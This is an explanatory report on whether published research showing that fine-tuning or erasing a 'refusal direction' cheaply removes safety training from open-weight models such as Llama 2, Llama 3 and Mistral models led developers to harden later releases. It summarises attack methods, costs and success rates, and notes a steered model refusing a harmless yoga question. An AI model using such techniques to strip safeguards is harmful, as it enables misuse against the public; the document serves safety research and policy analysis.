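# Whether outside safety findings on open-weight models changed developers' later releases

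## Open-weight models, refusal training and what would count as a response

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind it. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, as are most models from the French company Mistral and the gpt-oss models from OpenAI. Developers usually train such models to decline harmful requests. Since 2023, outside researchers have repeatedly shown that anyone who has the parameters can undo that training cheaply. Defenders of open release reply that outsiders find the faults and developers then build better models. The evidence for or against this claim is in the later models and in what the developers published about them.

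### Weights, refusal training and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next word. During training, the program predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and after each error a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of the weights file has the model. The file is also small enough to share. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), they take up about 60 gigabytes, or about 18 in a compressed form that fits on a high-end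 laptop.

After this first stage, a model continues a request for malware much as it continues a request for a recipe. In refusal training, which comes next, the developer trains the model further on examples of good replies, including some refusals, and rewards the replies that human or automated raters prefer. This changes the weights until a refusal is the most likely continuation of a harmful request, but most of what the model learned earlier remains in them.

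Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. Companies use it to fit a general model to one job, such as answering customers' questions. It changes the same weights that refusal training changed, so it can undo the effects of that training. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, reported that ten harmful examples made both Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful prompts. This cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. The altered models also complied with kinds of request that the examples did not cover, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had uncovered existing behaviour rather than taught anything new. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the refusals, though less. A firm that adapts a model for a school app could therefore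 remove some of the model's safeguards without noticing.

### Why a downloaded copy stays as it is

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that people can reach only through the company's servers. Outside evaluation then showed that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot withdraw that model in the same way. It can take down its own page and ask hosting companies to stop serving the model, which makes the model harder to get, but copies on other people's machines keep working. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise notes that no developer can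 ensure that every existing copy receives a safety update. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) called the open release of weights "irreversible" and distinguished open from closed models by whether their weights are available, largely for this reason.

Closed models have the same weakness when the provider sells fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues judged their safeguards just as easy and cheap to get round. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. Part of the disagreement is about what a closed provider does with its access. It can inspect customers' training data and, more importantly for the question here, change or withdraw the service after a bad result.

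Security updates partly solve the problem of flaws in ordinary software that has already been released, because users install them to protect themselves. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out that users have less incentive to update AI models, since a safety update often removes something the earlier version would do. Users who want the old behaviour have good reason to keep the old version. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) is more hopeful and suggests that attackers will lose interest in old models as better ones arrive with stronger protections. This works only if the newer protections hold, because attackers who can remove the newer model's refusals just as easily will have a more capable tool.

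A fix for a flaw in an open-weight model can reach the public only through a successor release, meaning the same developer's next model or filter.

### The many-eyes argument, in two halves

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it argued that opening the models would make them safer as outside developers tinkered with them (Fortune, 2023). The same article quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise", though OpenAI released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, two years later.

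In its strongest form, the argument is that a person with the weights can look inside the model, retrain it and run any number of tests without asking permission, while a customer of a closed service sees only replies. More people therefore examine an open model, using more varied methods than one company would think of or pay for, and they publish what they find. The developer uses those findings to train the next model, and competitors adopt the remedies, so the benefit spreads well beyond the model in which the flaw was first found. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) supports the claim about competitors, reporting that developers of closed models frequently adopt risk-mitigation practices that began with open ones. Meta still makes a version of the argument, describing open releases in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight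 Model to Date* (2026) as "part of how safety work advances across the field".

The argument joins two claims, one about finding flaws and one about fixing them, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

Outsiders have a good record of finding flaws in open-weight models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and the experiments on Llama and Mistral models exposed flaws. People clearly did examine refusal training, but public access doesn't guarantee such scrutiny. *Trusting Strangers*, an essay on software security, observes that people may never inspect public code, and that flaws in it have gone unnoticed for decades. Attackers are a more serious worry, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they may be able to use an open-weight model to discover weaknesses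 in similar closed ones.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker when it comes to fixing flaws. A programmer who finds a bug in a public code library can write a repair and offer it to the maintainers, who can distribute it to all users. A researcher who finds a flaw in Llama 2 can publish the result, or even an improved copy of the model, but only Meta trains Llama 3. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, expects only some of the good history of open-source software to carry over to AI models, citing differences that include the cost of development and the concentration of the work in a handful of companies. The argument that openness leads to fixes therefore depends on decisions inside those companies.

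Whether a developer responds also depends on whether a fix exists. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make them hard to remove. A company might accept a finding and still have no good way to fix the problem in the weights.

None of this settles whether open release is wise. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in favour of it. Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), quoted him as saying he was more worried about centralization than about any of the specific risks others raise. That argument does not depend on whether developers fixed their models.

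### The releases

Three developers are relevant here, and their releases overlap. Mistral has published the most models of the three, and its *Models Overview* lists four of the models below for the second half of 2024 alone.

| Month | Developer | Release | Weights public at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | Yes |
| September 2023 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | Yes |
| December 2023 | Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | Yes |
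| April 2024 | Meta | Llama 3 | Yes |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 | Yes |
| July 2024 | Mistral | Mistral Nemo, Mistral Large 2 | Yes |
| September 2024 | Mistral | Pixtral 12B | Yes |
| November 2024 | Mistral | Pixtral Large | Yes |
| December 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.3 | Yes |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | Yes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Yes |
| December 2025 | Mistral | Mistral Large 3, Ministral 3 | Yes |
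| March 2026 | Mistral | Mistral Small 4 | Yes |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | No |
| April 2026 | Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Yes |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Yes |

The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates that Muse Spark Open is the open-weight form of a later version of Muse Spark. Meta therefore did not release the weights of a new model during the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer.

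### Grading a response

A developer that takes an outside finding seriously can act on it in five places:

- the weights, by training the successor so that its refusals survive the reported attack better
- the tests before release, by trying the attack on its own model first
- the companion filter, a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of the main one
- the documents, above all the model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits
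- the decision to release, by delaying a model, keeping it closed or publishing only a smaller one

These responses are not equally strong. Casper and colleagues consider filters worth releasing but trivial for a user to switch off. Tests don't change the model, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats them as necessary, because a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning, which is deliberate retraining to make a model dangerous. The decision to release matters most because it is the last one the developer controls. For the same reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks for a separate margin of safety for open-weight models: most protections a company applies while running a service are unavailable once the weights are released.

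Four grades describe how well the public record ties a change in any of these places to a finding:

- Stated response: the developer itself links the change to the outside finding.
- Matched change: a later change addresses the reported flaw specifically, but the developer does not name the finding as its cause.
- Coincidence in time only: something about safety changed after the finding, without addressing that flaw in particular.
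- No visible response: nothing in the public record changed.

Suppose an invented company, Northlake, releases Model A in January. In March, a university group reports that a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning makes Model A comply with 90% of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Northlake releases Model B in December. If Northlake cites the group in Model B's model card and reports that it repeated the group's attack before release, the grade is "stated response". If it reports the same attack but cites nobody, the grade is "matched change". If it reports only that Model B refuses more harmful requests in normal use, the grade is "coincidence in time", because the group never disputed how Model A behaved before fine-tuning. If Northlake reuses the old safety text word for word, the grade is "no visible response".

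Now suppose Northlake did cite the group and repeat the attack, and Model B complied with 88% of the requests. Northlake's tests would still get the top grade, but the weights would get the bottom one unless Northlake described some attempt to harden them. A single release can therefore have several grades, and a high grade shows that the developer responded to a finding, not that it solved the problem.

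Muse Spark Open is a borderline case. Meta wrote that open weights carry their own considerations and that it had given the model additional safety training "for that reason". Meta therefore linked a change in the weights to openness in general, but not to any outside finding. Its announcement reports strong safeguards but no test of whether they survive fine-tuning, so based on the announcement alone, the change is a coincidence in time.

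### Silence, and rival causes

A missing entry in a model card is weak evidence that a company did nothing. Henderson and colleagues found that most companies keep their safeguards private even when they release the model, and urged them not to withhold safety methods for competitive advantage. Casper and colleagues found a similar problem with training data filtering, where model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much compute it took. A company may also have legal or security reasons for not discussing an attack that still works. The grade "no visible response" therefore applies only to the public record, and the company may have responded without disclosing it.

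When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can learn some of what the developer hasn't said by running the old attack on the new model and seeing whether it has become harder. They cannot check a company's private tests this way, or a model it decided not to release.

The opposite mistake is to credit a finding with every change that came after it, since law or internal testing may also be the cause. Mistral's public register lists release and retirement dates for its Medium models and classes each as a "General Purpose AI Model", the term used in the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of such models to document them, so a new document from Mistral may be due more to the Act than to outside research. In April 2026 Meta published an updated risk framework along with a safety report on Muse Spark, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced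 AI* (2026). A company that tests its own models this way could find a weakness before outsiders do, or without reading their work.

Commercial motives are probably the hardest explanation to rule out, as Meta's closed release of Muse Spark in April 2026 shows. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported that the reason given was the risks of advanced AI. Safety concerns could explain the closed release, but so could two other factors. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes a company that had turned to models it could keep proprietary and charge for, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) notes the middling reception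 of the Llama family that Muse replaced. Zuckerberg promised new open models on the day of the launch, and Meta released one four months later.

Timing and comparisons between developers can help narrow down why a release changed. Training a large model takes months, so a paper published three weeks before a release is very unlikely to have affected the weights, though it might have affected the model card. A new law tends to prompt changes from all the developers it covers at about the same time. If only one developer changes its practices soon after a finding about its own model, the finding is more likely to be the cause.

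## Experiments that removed refusals by further training

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, to refuse harmful requests. By the end of October 2023, four papers had shown that a little further training removes those refusals. Researchers have since repeated the experiment on Llama 3, on its updates and on other companies' models. Comparing the results gives a rough indication of whether Meta's later models resisted further training any better.

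### Llama 2-Chat in October 2023

Llama 2-Chat came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B). Meta had put considerable work into its refusals. According to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), the company hired more than 350 people for the first of three stages of safety training and spent several months testing the model with hostile prompts to find weaknesses.

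In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat, and six models from four other organisations, on 100 harmful questions with answers. This took about an hour per model on one GPU. They then asked each model 200 harmful questions from three categories that the training had not covered. Before the training, neither Llama 2-Chat model gave a forbidden answer to any of these questions. Afterwards, the 7B model did so 98.5% of the time and the 13B model 99.5%. The other six models started between 8% and 25.5% and finished between 98% and 99.5%, so Meta's more thorough safety training had lowered the starting rate but gave no protection against the attack. Training on 50 examples was enough to bring the 13B model to 93%.

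The altered models were about as capable as before. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading, the 7B model's average went from 47.2 to 47.3 and the 13B model's from 55.8 to 55.1. The training was entirely in English, but it also raised the 13B model's rate of forbidden answers in other languages, from about 19% to 98.5% in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the experiment that Henderson and colleagues later summarised for policymakers. They wrote 330 test prompts based on uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 50% after training on ten harmful examples, and to about 80% after 50 or 100. Training on the ten examples updated the weights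 only five times. These figures are lower than those of Yang and colleagues, probably in part because half-helpful answers did not count.

The remaining two papers share three authors, so they are not fully independent. Gade and colleagues altered the 13B model for less than $200. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, its refusal rate fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and to zero when it had three tries at each instruction. The researchers also wrote 783 prompts of their own and hired three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The altered model followed about 99.5% of the instructions in most categories, and 90% of those asking for hate speech. It did slightly worse than the original on most of eight general ability tests.

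Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. The largest was the most capable open-weight model available when Meta released it. They used one GPU and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their budget, again under $200, covered both the GPU and producing the training data. The 70B model's refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% on the 783 prompts, and it refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. Its score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, rose from 0.62 to 0.63. The unaltered models still refused 35% to 55% of the time when the researchers tried a simple prompting trick on them. A later revision of the paper added Mistral's Mixtral, with similar results, though its MMLU score fell from 0.683 to 0.676.

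Both teams kept their altered models and training data private. Both asked developers to assess the risk from fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model's weights, a request specific enough to check later model cards against. Lermen and colleagues observed that Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its safety training at length but did not discuss this kind of attack. Qi and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI before publishing and expected some changes to its paid fine-tuning service.

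### Llama 3 and later models

Llama 3 came out about six months after these papers. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed Llama 3's refusals in July 2024. The 8B model took five minutes and less than $0.50 on one A100, a common data-centre GPU. The 70B model took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to about one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model. The 8B model could also be altered in half an hour on a free cloud service.

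Volkov measured the effect on HarmBench, another public set of harmful prompts. Outside the copyright category, which has a different scoring rule, the original 8B model complied with 0% to 23% of prompts, depending on the category, and the altered one with 86% to 97%. For the 70B model, the ranges were 6% to 40% before and 91% to 100% after. Most ability scores stayed close to the originals, which Volkov describes as minimal degradation. But the mathematics score fell from about 76 to 68 for the 8B model and from 92 to 87 for the 70B model with the standard method.

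*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is mainly about a different way of removing refusals, but it separately repeats the fine-tuning result on Llama 3 8B. The training took about ten minutes on one A100. The paper notes that the training is easy but putting together good training data takes real effort.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, extended the series to Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, in sizes from 1B to 405B. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, but complied with up to 95% after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples to remove their safeguards. The original Llama 3.3 70B, the newest model in the group, complied noticeably more often than the other originals.

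Experiments published in 2026 tested more models under the same conditions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models from the Llama and Mistral families and the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They tried 40 variations of each attack on each model and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering. *RefusalGuard* (2026) used ten harmful examples for training, the smallest number Qi and colleagues had used. Google's Gemma 2 2B then complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, and Qwen2.5 7B with between 72% and 79%.

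### Harmless training data

Training on harmless data causes a smaller loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues measured this by training Llama 2-Chat 7B on three popular harmless datasets, following Meta's recommended procedure. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from under 1% to 16.1%, 12.1% and 18.8%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on two of the datasets, the share rose from about 5% to 31.8% and 23.9%. Mixing 500 or 1,000 refusals into the harmless data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's 31.8% to around 20%.

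The most thorough test of this effect is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers fine-tuned eight models on harmless data, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B and several sizes of Qwen3, to produce 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate was 0.7% before fine-tuning. In its weakened versions, the rate rose to between 34% and 59% with light fine-tuning, and to between 53.5% and 84.4% when the researchers retrained all the weights. Ministral 8B's rate rose from 24.3% to 91.7% in the worst case.

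The effect depended heavily on the kind of training data. General collections of instructions and answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 light fine-tunes of the seven main models. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, except in OLMo 2 13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B initially declined to explain how to rob a bank. It still declined after training on 1,600 mathematics problems, but began to list the steps after training on 1,600 general examples.

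When the researchers repeated a run with the same model and data and changed only the random starting point, harmful compliance still typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. A company that adapts one of these models therefore has to test the copy it intends to use, rather than rely on someone else's test of a model trained the same way.

### Why so little training is enough

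The effect spread to Chinese and French even though the training examples contained neither language, which supports Henderson and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning uncovers behaviour a model already had. Qi and colleagues inferred that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

Several findings fit this explanation. Ability scores mostly held steady when refusals were removed, whereas they should have fallen if both depended on the same changes to the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues tested the relevant knowledge directly with multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, and accuracy hardly changed when the refusals disappeared. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined the weights themselves in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* Using artificial data that let them control what made a request unsafe, they found that three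 common methods of safety training changed the weights only "minimally". The changes separated unsafe requests from safe ones by steering them into a region where part of the network produces almost no response, and left the rest of the model's processing largely as before.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning erases the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which would be deeper damage. Qi and colleagues raised this possibility for harmless data but did not test it. Cao and colleagues tested it with a simple detector that scores a request as harmful or harmless from a model's internal activity. They fitted the detector to each original model and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it worked as well in all 138 versions as it had in the original models. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranked the harmful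 one higher more than 99.8% of the time, even in models that complied with most harmful requests.

The difference appeared slightly later, just before the answer begins. At that point, the detector missed 39% of harmful requests in the median case in the versions with weakened refusals, because the requests' scores had drifted towards the harmless side. The scores drifted further in models whose compliance had risen more. So the models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on the reply. This is strong evidence against forgetting, at least when the training data is harmless, though Cao and colleagues caution that a detector can find information in a model that the model does not use.

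The result also suggests that if a model already recognises harmful requests, showing it more examples would do little to repair it. A developer would need to make it harder to break the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Other research traces much of that link to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

### Whether removal became harder

The table brings together the experiments on successive Llama models.

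| Model | Experiment | Time and hardware | Cost | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B | Yang and colleagues | About 1 GPU-hour | – | Forbidden answers: 0% to 98.5% and 99.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Qi and colleagues | – | – | Worst-graded answers: 0.3% to 80% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Gade and colleagues | Tens of GPU-hours | Under $200 | Refusals: 99% to 2% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Lermen and colleagues | One GPU | Under $200, with data | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% |
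| Llama 3 8B | Volkov | 5 minutes, one A100 | Under $0.50 | Compliance: 0–23% to 86–97% |
| Llama 3 8B | *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | About 10 minutes, one A100 | – | Refusals largely disabled |
| Llama 3 70B | Volkov | 45 minutes, one A100 | Under $2.50 | Compliance: 6–40% to 91–100% |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3, 1B to 405B | Dombrowski and colleagues | Eight H100 GPUs available | – | Compliance: typically under 5% to as much as 95% |

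At the 70B size, the reported cost fell from under $200 for Llama 2 to under $2.50 for Llama 3 in nine months. The two figures count different things, so the drop doesn't by itself show that Llama 3's safeguards were far weaker. Lermen and colleagues included the cost of producing training data, while Volkov reused data from the two earlier papers and counted only GPU time. Both figures are also upper limits, and only Volkov was trying to make the process as fast as possible.

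Cheaper hardware doesn't explain the fall in cost. Gade and colleagues assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, whereas Volkov's cost limit for the 70B model allows up to about $3.30. Better software explains much more of it. Volkov attributes the improvement to advances in training methods, which would also have made Llama 2 cheaper to alter.

The amount of training needed to remove refusals varies as much between experimenters as between model generations. Yang and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour for Llama 2-Chat 13B, while Gade and colleagues needed tens of hours for the same model in the same month. A fall of similar size from one generation to the next is therefore very weak evidence about the safeguards.

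Volkov also gives a longer trend in the compute needed to remove refusals, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is the weakest because it isn't based on removing refusals. Volkov took the time another project needed to teach a 7B model to follow instructions and scaled it up to a 65B model. Part of the trend comes from having fewer weights to train, since the comparison is meant to hold ability constant and models of a given ability have become much smaller.

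The series is better at ruling out a large improvement. If Meta had made Llama 3 substantially more resistant to fine-tuning, cheap attacks should have started to fail or to leave many refusals in place, and none of these experiments found that. Llama 3 came out six months after the October 2023 papers, which may have been too soon for them to influence it. But Llama 3.3 came out fourteen months after them, and further training removed its refusals too. On this evidence, the weights of the Llama 3 family show no change that corresponds to the papers' findings.

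The results for harmless data point the same way. Qi and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both retrained all the weights, using two of the same datasets. In Qi's experiments, Llama 2-Chat 7B gave answers that received the worst grade 12% and 16% of the time. In Cao's, Llama 3.1 8B complied with more than half of harmful requests. The scoring, prompts and length of training differed, so these numbers don't establish that the newer model was more fragile, but they give no reason to think it was sturdier.

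A proper test would apply the same attack, with the same budget and prompts, to each model. Dombrowski and colleagues nearly did this, but they took each model size from a particular release, so the effects of size and release date are mixed together. Hossain and colleagues kept the conditions constant and compared models before and after the developers' final stages of training, which include refusal training. They found signs that those stages affected resistance to tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. Neither they nor Cao and colleagues tested Llama 4 or Meta's Muse models. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a separate case, because the company removed the refusals itself before release.

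### Willingness and ability

A refusal rate measures only whether a model tries to answer, so an attack can count as successful even if the model produces gibberish, as Volkov points out. Some researchers also had people grade the answers. Gade and colleagues had a person rate how useful each answer was, and the altered model's averages fell between "moderately" and "very" helpful. Two raters working with Yang and colleagues gave 76% of the altered 13B model's answers the worst of five grades for harm. These ratings reflect how the answers read to the graders, and nobody tested whether the instructions would work.

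The AdvBench refusal rates in both *BadLlama* and the 70B experiment come from software that searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot". *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this method misses refusals in fine-tuned models, which word them differently. The true refusal rates may therefore have been somewhat higher than reported. The error is unlikely to be large, since people who read the answers to the other set of prompts also found very few refusals. AdvBench's coverage is also uneven, as 24 of its 520 instructions are variations on how to build a bomb, while it barely covers biological weapons.

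Dombrowski and colleagues tried to combine willingness and knowledge in one score by multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model complied with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related science. A model that answers 85% of the questions correctly scores about 0.03 if it complies with 4% of the requests and about 0.81 if it complies with 95%. Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. Without safeguards, the scores rose with size because accuracy on the biology questions went from around 55% for the 1B model to around 85% for the 405B model. The same loss of refusals therefore matters more in a more capable model, and testing the original version would not reveal the difference.

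Fine-tuning also reduced the quality of the models' written answers, which the knowledge scores did not reflect. On harmless trivia questions, the altered models' written answers scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals', with a smaller loss in the larger models. An attacker may therefore end up with a model that has as much knowledge as before but produces worse explanations.

The combined score is only a proxy. It may overstate the danger, because the knowledge questions are harmless and a model may do better on them than on a real request for help with a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no public test that paired realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts, and they noted that publishing one could itself be a security risk.

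## Experiments that traced refusal to one internal direction

A fine-tuned model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful, so the link between recognising and refusing must be easy to break. In June 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and five colleagues, showed that much of that link was a one-dimensional part of the internal activity in 13 open-weight chat models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased that part, and refused harmless ones when the researchers added to it.

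### Internal activity as a list of numbers

While a model processes a prompt, it holds a long list of numbers for each word. Every layer of the network adjusts these numbers, and their final values determine which word is likely to come next. These lists are the model's internal activity, which changes with every prompt, unlike the weights. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models whose lists ranged from 1,536 numbers in the smallest to 5,120 in the largest.

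A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of thousands marks one in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a straight line along which the point can move. Researchers have found directions that correspond to a text's language, sentiment and topic. The further the activity lies along such a direction, the more strongly the text has the corresponding property.

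Suppose a toy model's activity consists of only two numbers, and its refusals depend on how far that activity extends along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request for help with burgling a house produces the activity (10, 5). Its component along the direction is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Removing this component means subtracting ten times the direction, or (6, 8), which leaves (4, −3). The component is now 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so nothing in the activity triggers a refusal. The subtraction preserves any information at right angles to the direction, such as the fact that the request is about houses.

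The same arithmetic can also cause a refusal. If a harmless question about fitting a lock produces (4, −3), adding (6, 8) gives (10, 5), and the toy model refuses to answer.

In a real model, this operation removes one dimension out of thousands. It was therefore surprising that refusal depended so heavily on one dimension, since models refuse requests as varied as malware and hate speech.

### Results in 13 models

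The 13 models had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese Yi models. Each model had its own refusal direction. The researchers gave each unaltered model 100 harmful requests, and the models refused nearly all of them. After the researchers erased the refusal direction, the models refused less often, and Meta's safety filter, Llama Guard 2, classed many more of their answers as unsafe.

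They then added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses could strain the body. Erasing the direction had shown that the models need it to refuse, and this second test showed that it can also cause refusals of harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues also tested the altered Llama 2 and Qwen models on 159 HarmBench requests and measured how often they gave harmful answers.

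| Model | Original | Direction removed, default instructions kept | Direction removed, no default instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A model reads its default instructions, or system prompt, before the user's request. Llama 2's system prompt contained explicit safety guidelines, and with it in place the altered 70B model still gave very few harmful answers. This protects a service that Meta or another company runs, but anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the prompt out. The guidelines don't fully explain the gap between Llama 2 and Qwen, since further tests suggested that Llama 2 responds more strongly to system prompts in general.

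Even without the default instructions, between a fifth and two fifths of the Llama 2 attempts failed. The single direction therefore accounts for most of Llama 2's refusals on this test, but perhaps not all. Some failed attempts could have been answers too poor to count as harmful, rather than refusals.

Removing the direction barely changed models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9 to 79.8 on a general knowledge exam and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where scores dropped consistently (from 61.8 to 59.5 for Llama 3 70B). Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, so a model that no longer refuses might well answer them differently.

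Altering a 70B model this way cost less than $5 in computing. A month later, Volkov fine-tuned Llama 3 70B for under $2.50, so the new method did not make removing refusal much cheaper. Arditi and colleagues wrote that it "marginally lowers the bar" and does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. Their more important result was the explanation of why removal is cheap.

The researchers also cautioned that their result might not hold for larger models, closed models or models developed later. They described their work as an existence proof and said their method of identifying the direction was probably not the best. They considered every available measure of an altered model's coherence flawed. They also did not know what the direction represents inside the model. The term "refusal direction" describes its effect, but it might represent something like harm or danger.

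### One direction, several, or a cone

Later researchers found other directions with the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues found cone-shaped regions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in which every direction controls refusal. In a two-dimensional cone, two directions at right angles each control refusal, and so does every direction between them. All the models tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones.

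The directions in a cone might all act on the same mechanism. To check this, the researchers looked for independent directions, meaning that erasing one did not change how strongly another appeared in any later layer. They found several. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and erasing four or more produced more than erasing the original single direction. This is good evidence that the model has more than one mechanism for refusing, although the search aimed for the same target answers each time and may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

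Their search also found single directions with fewer side effects. Llama 3 8B scored 52.8 on TruthfulQA unaltered, 48.7 with the direction found by the 2024 method removed, and 51.0 with the new one removed. The original direction evidently represented something else besides refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models refuse differently depending on the reason. It compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of tasks the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the kinds had clearly different directions, some of them almost at right angles. Yet in all three models tested, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, and the model began to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal, such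 as whether the model mentioned illegality or said that it isn't human.

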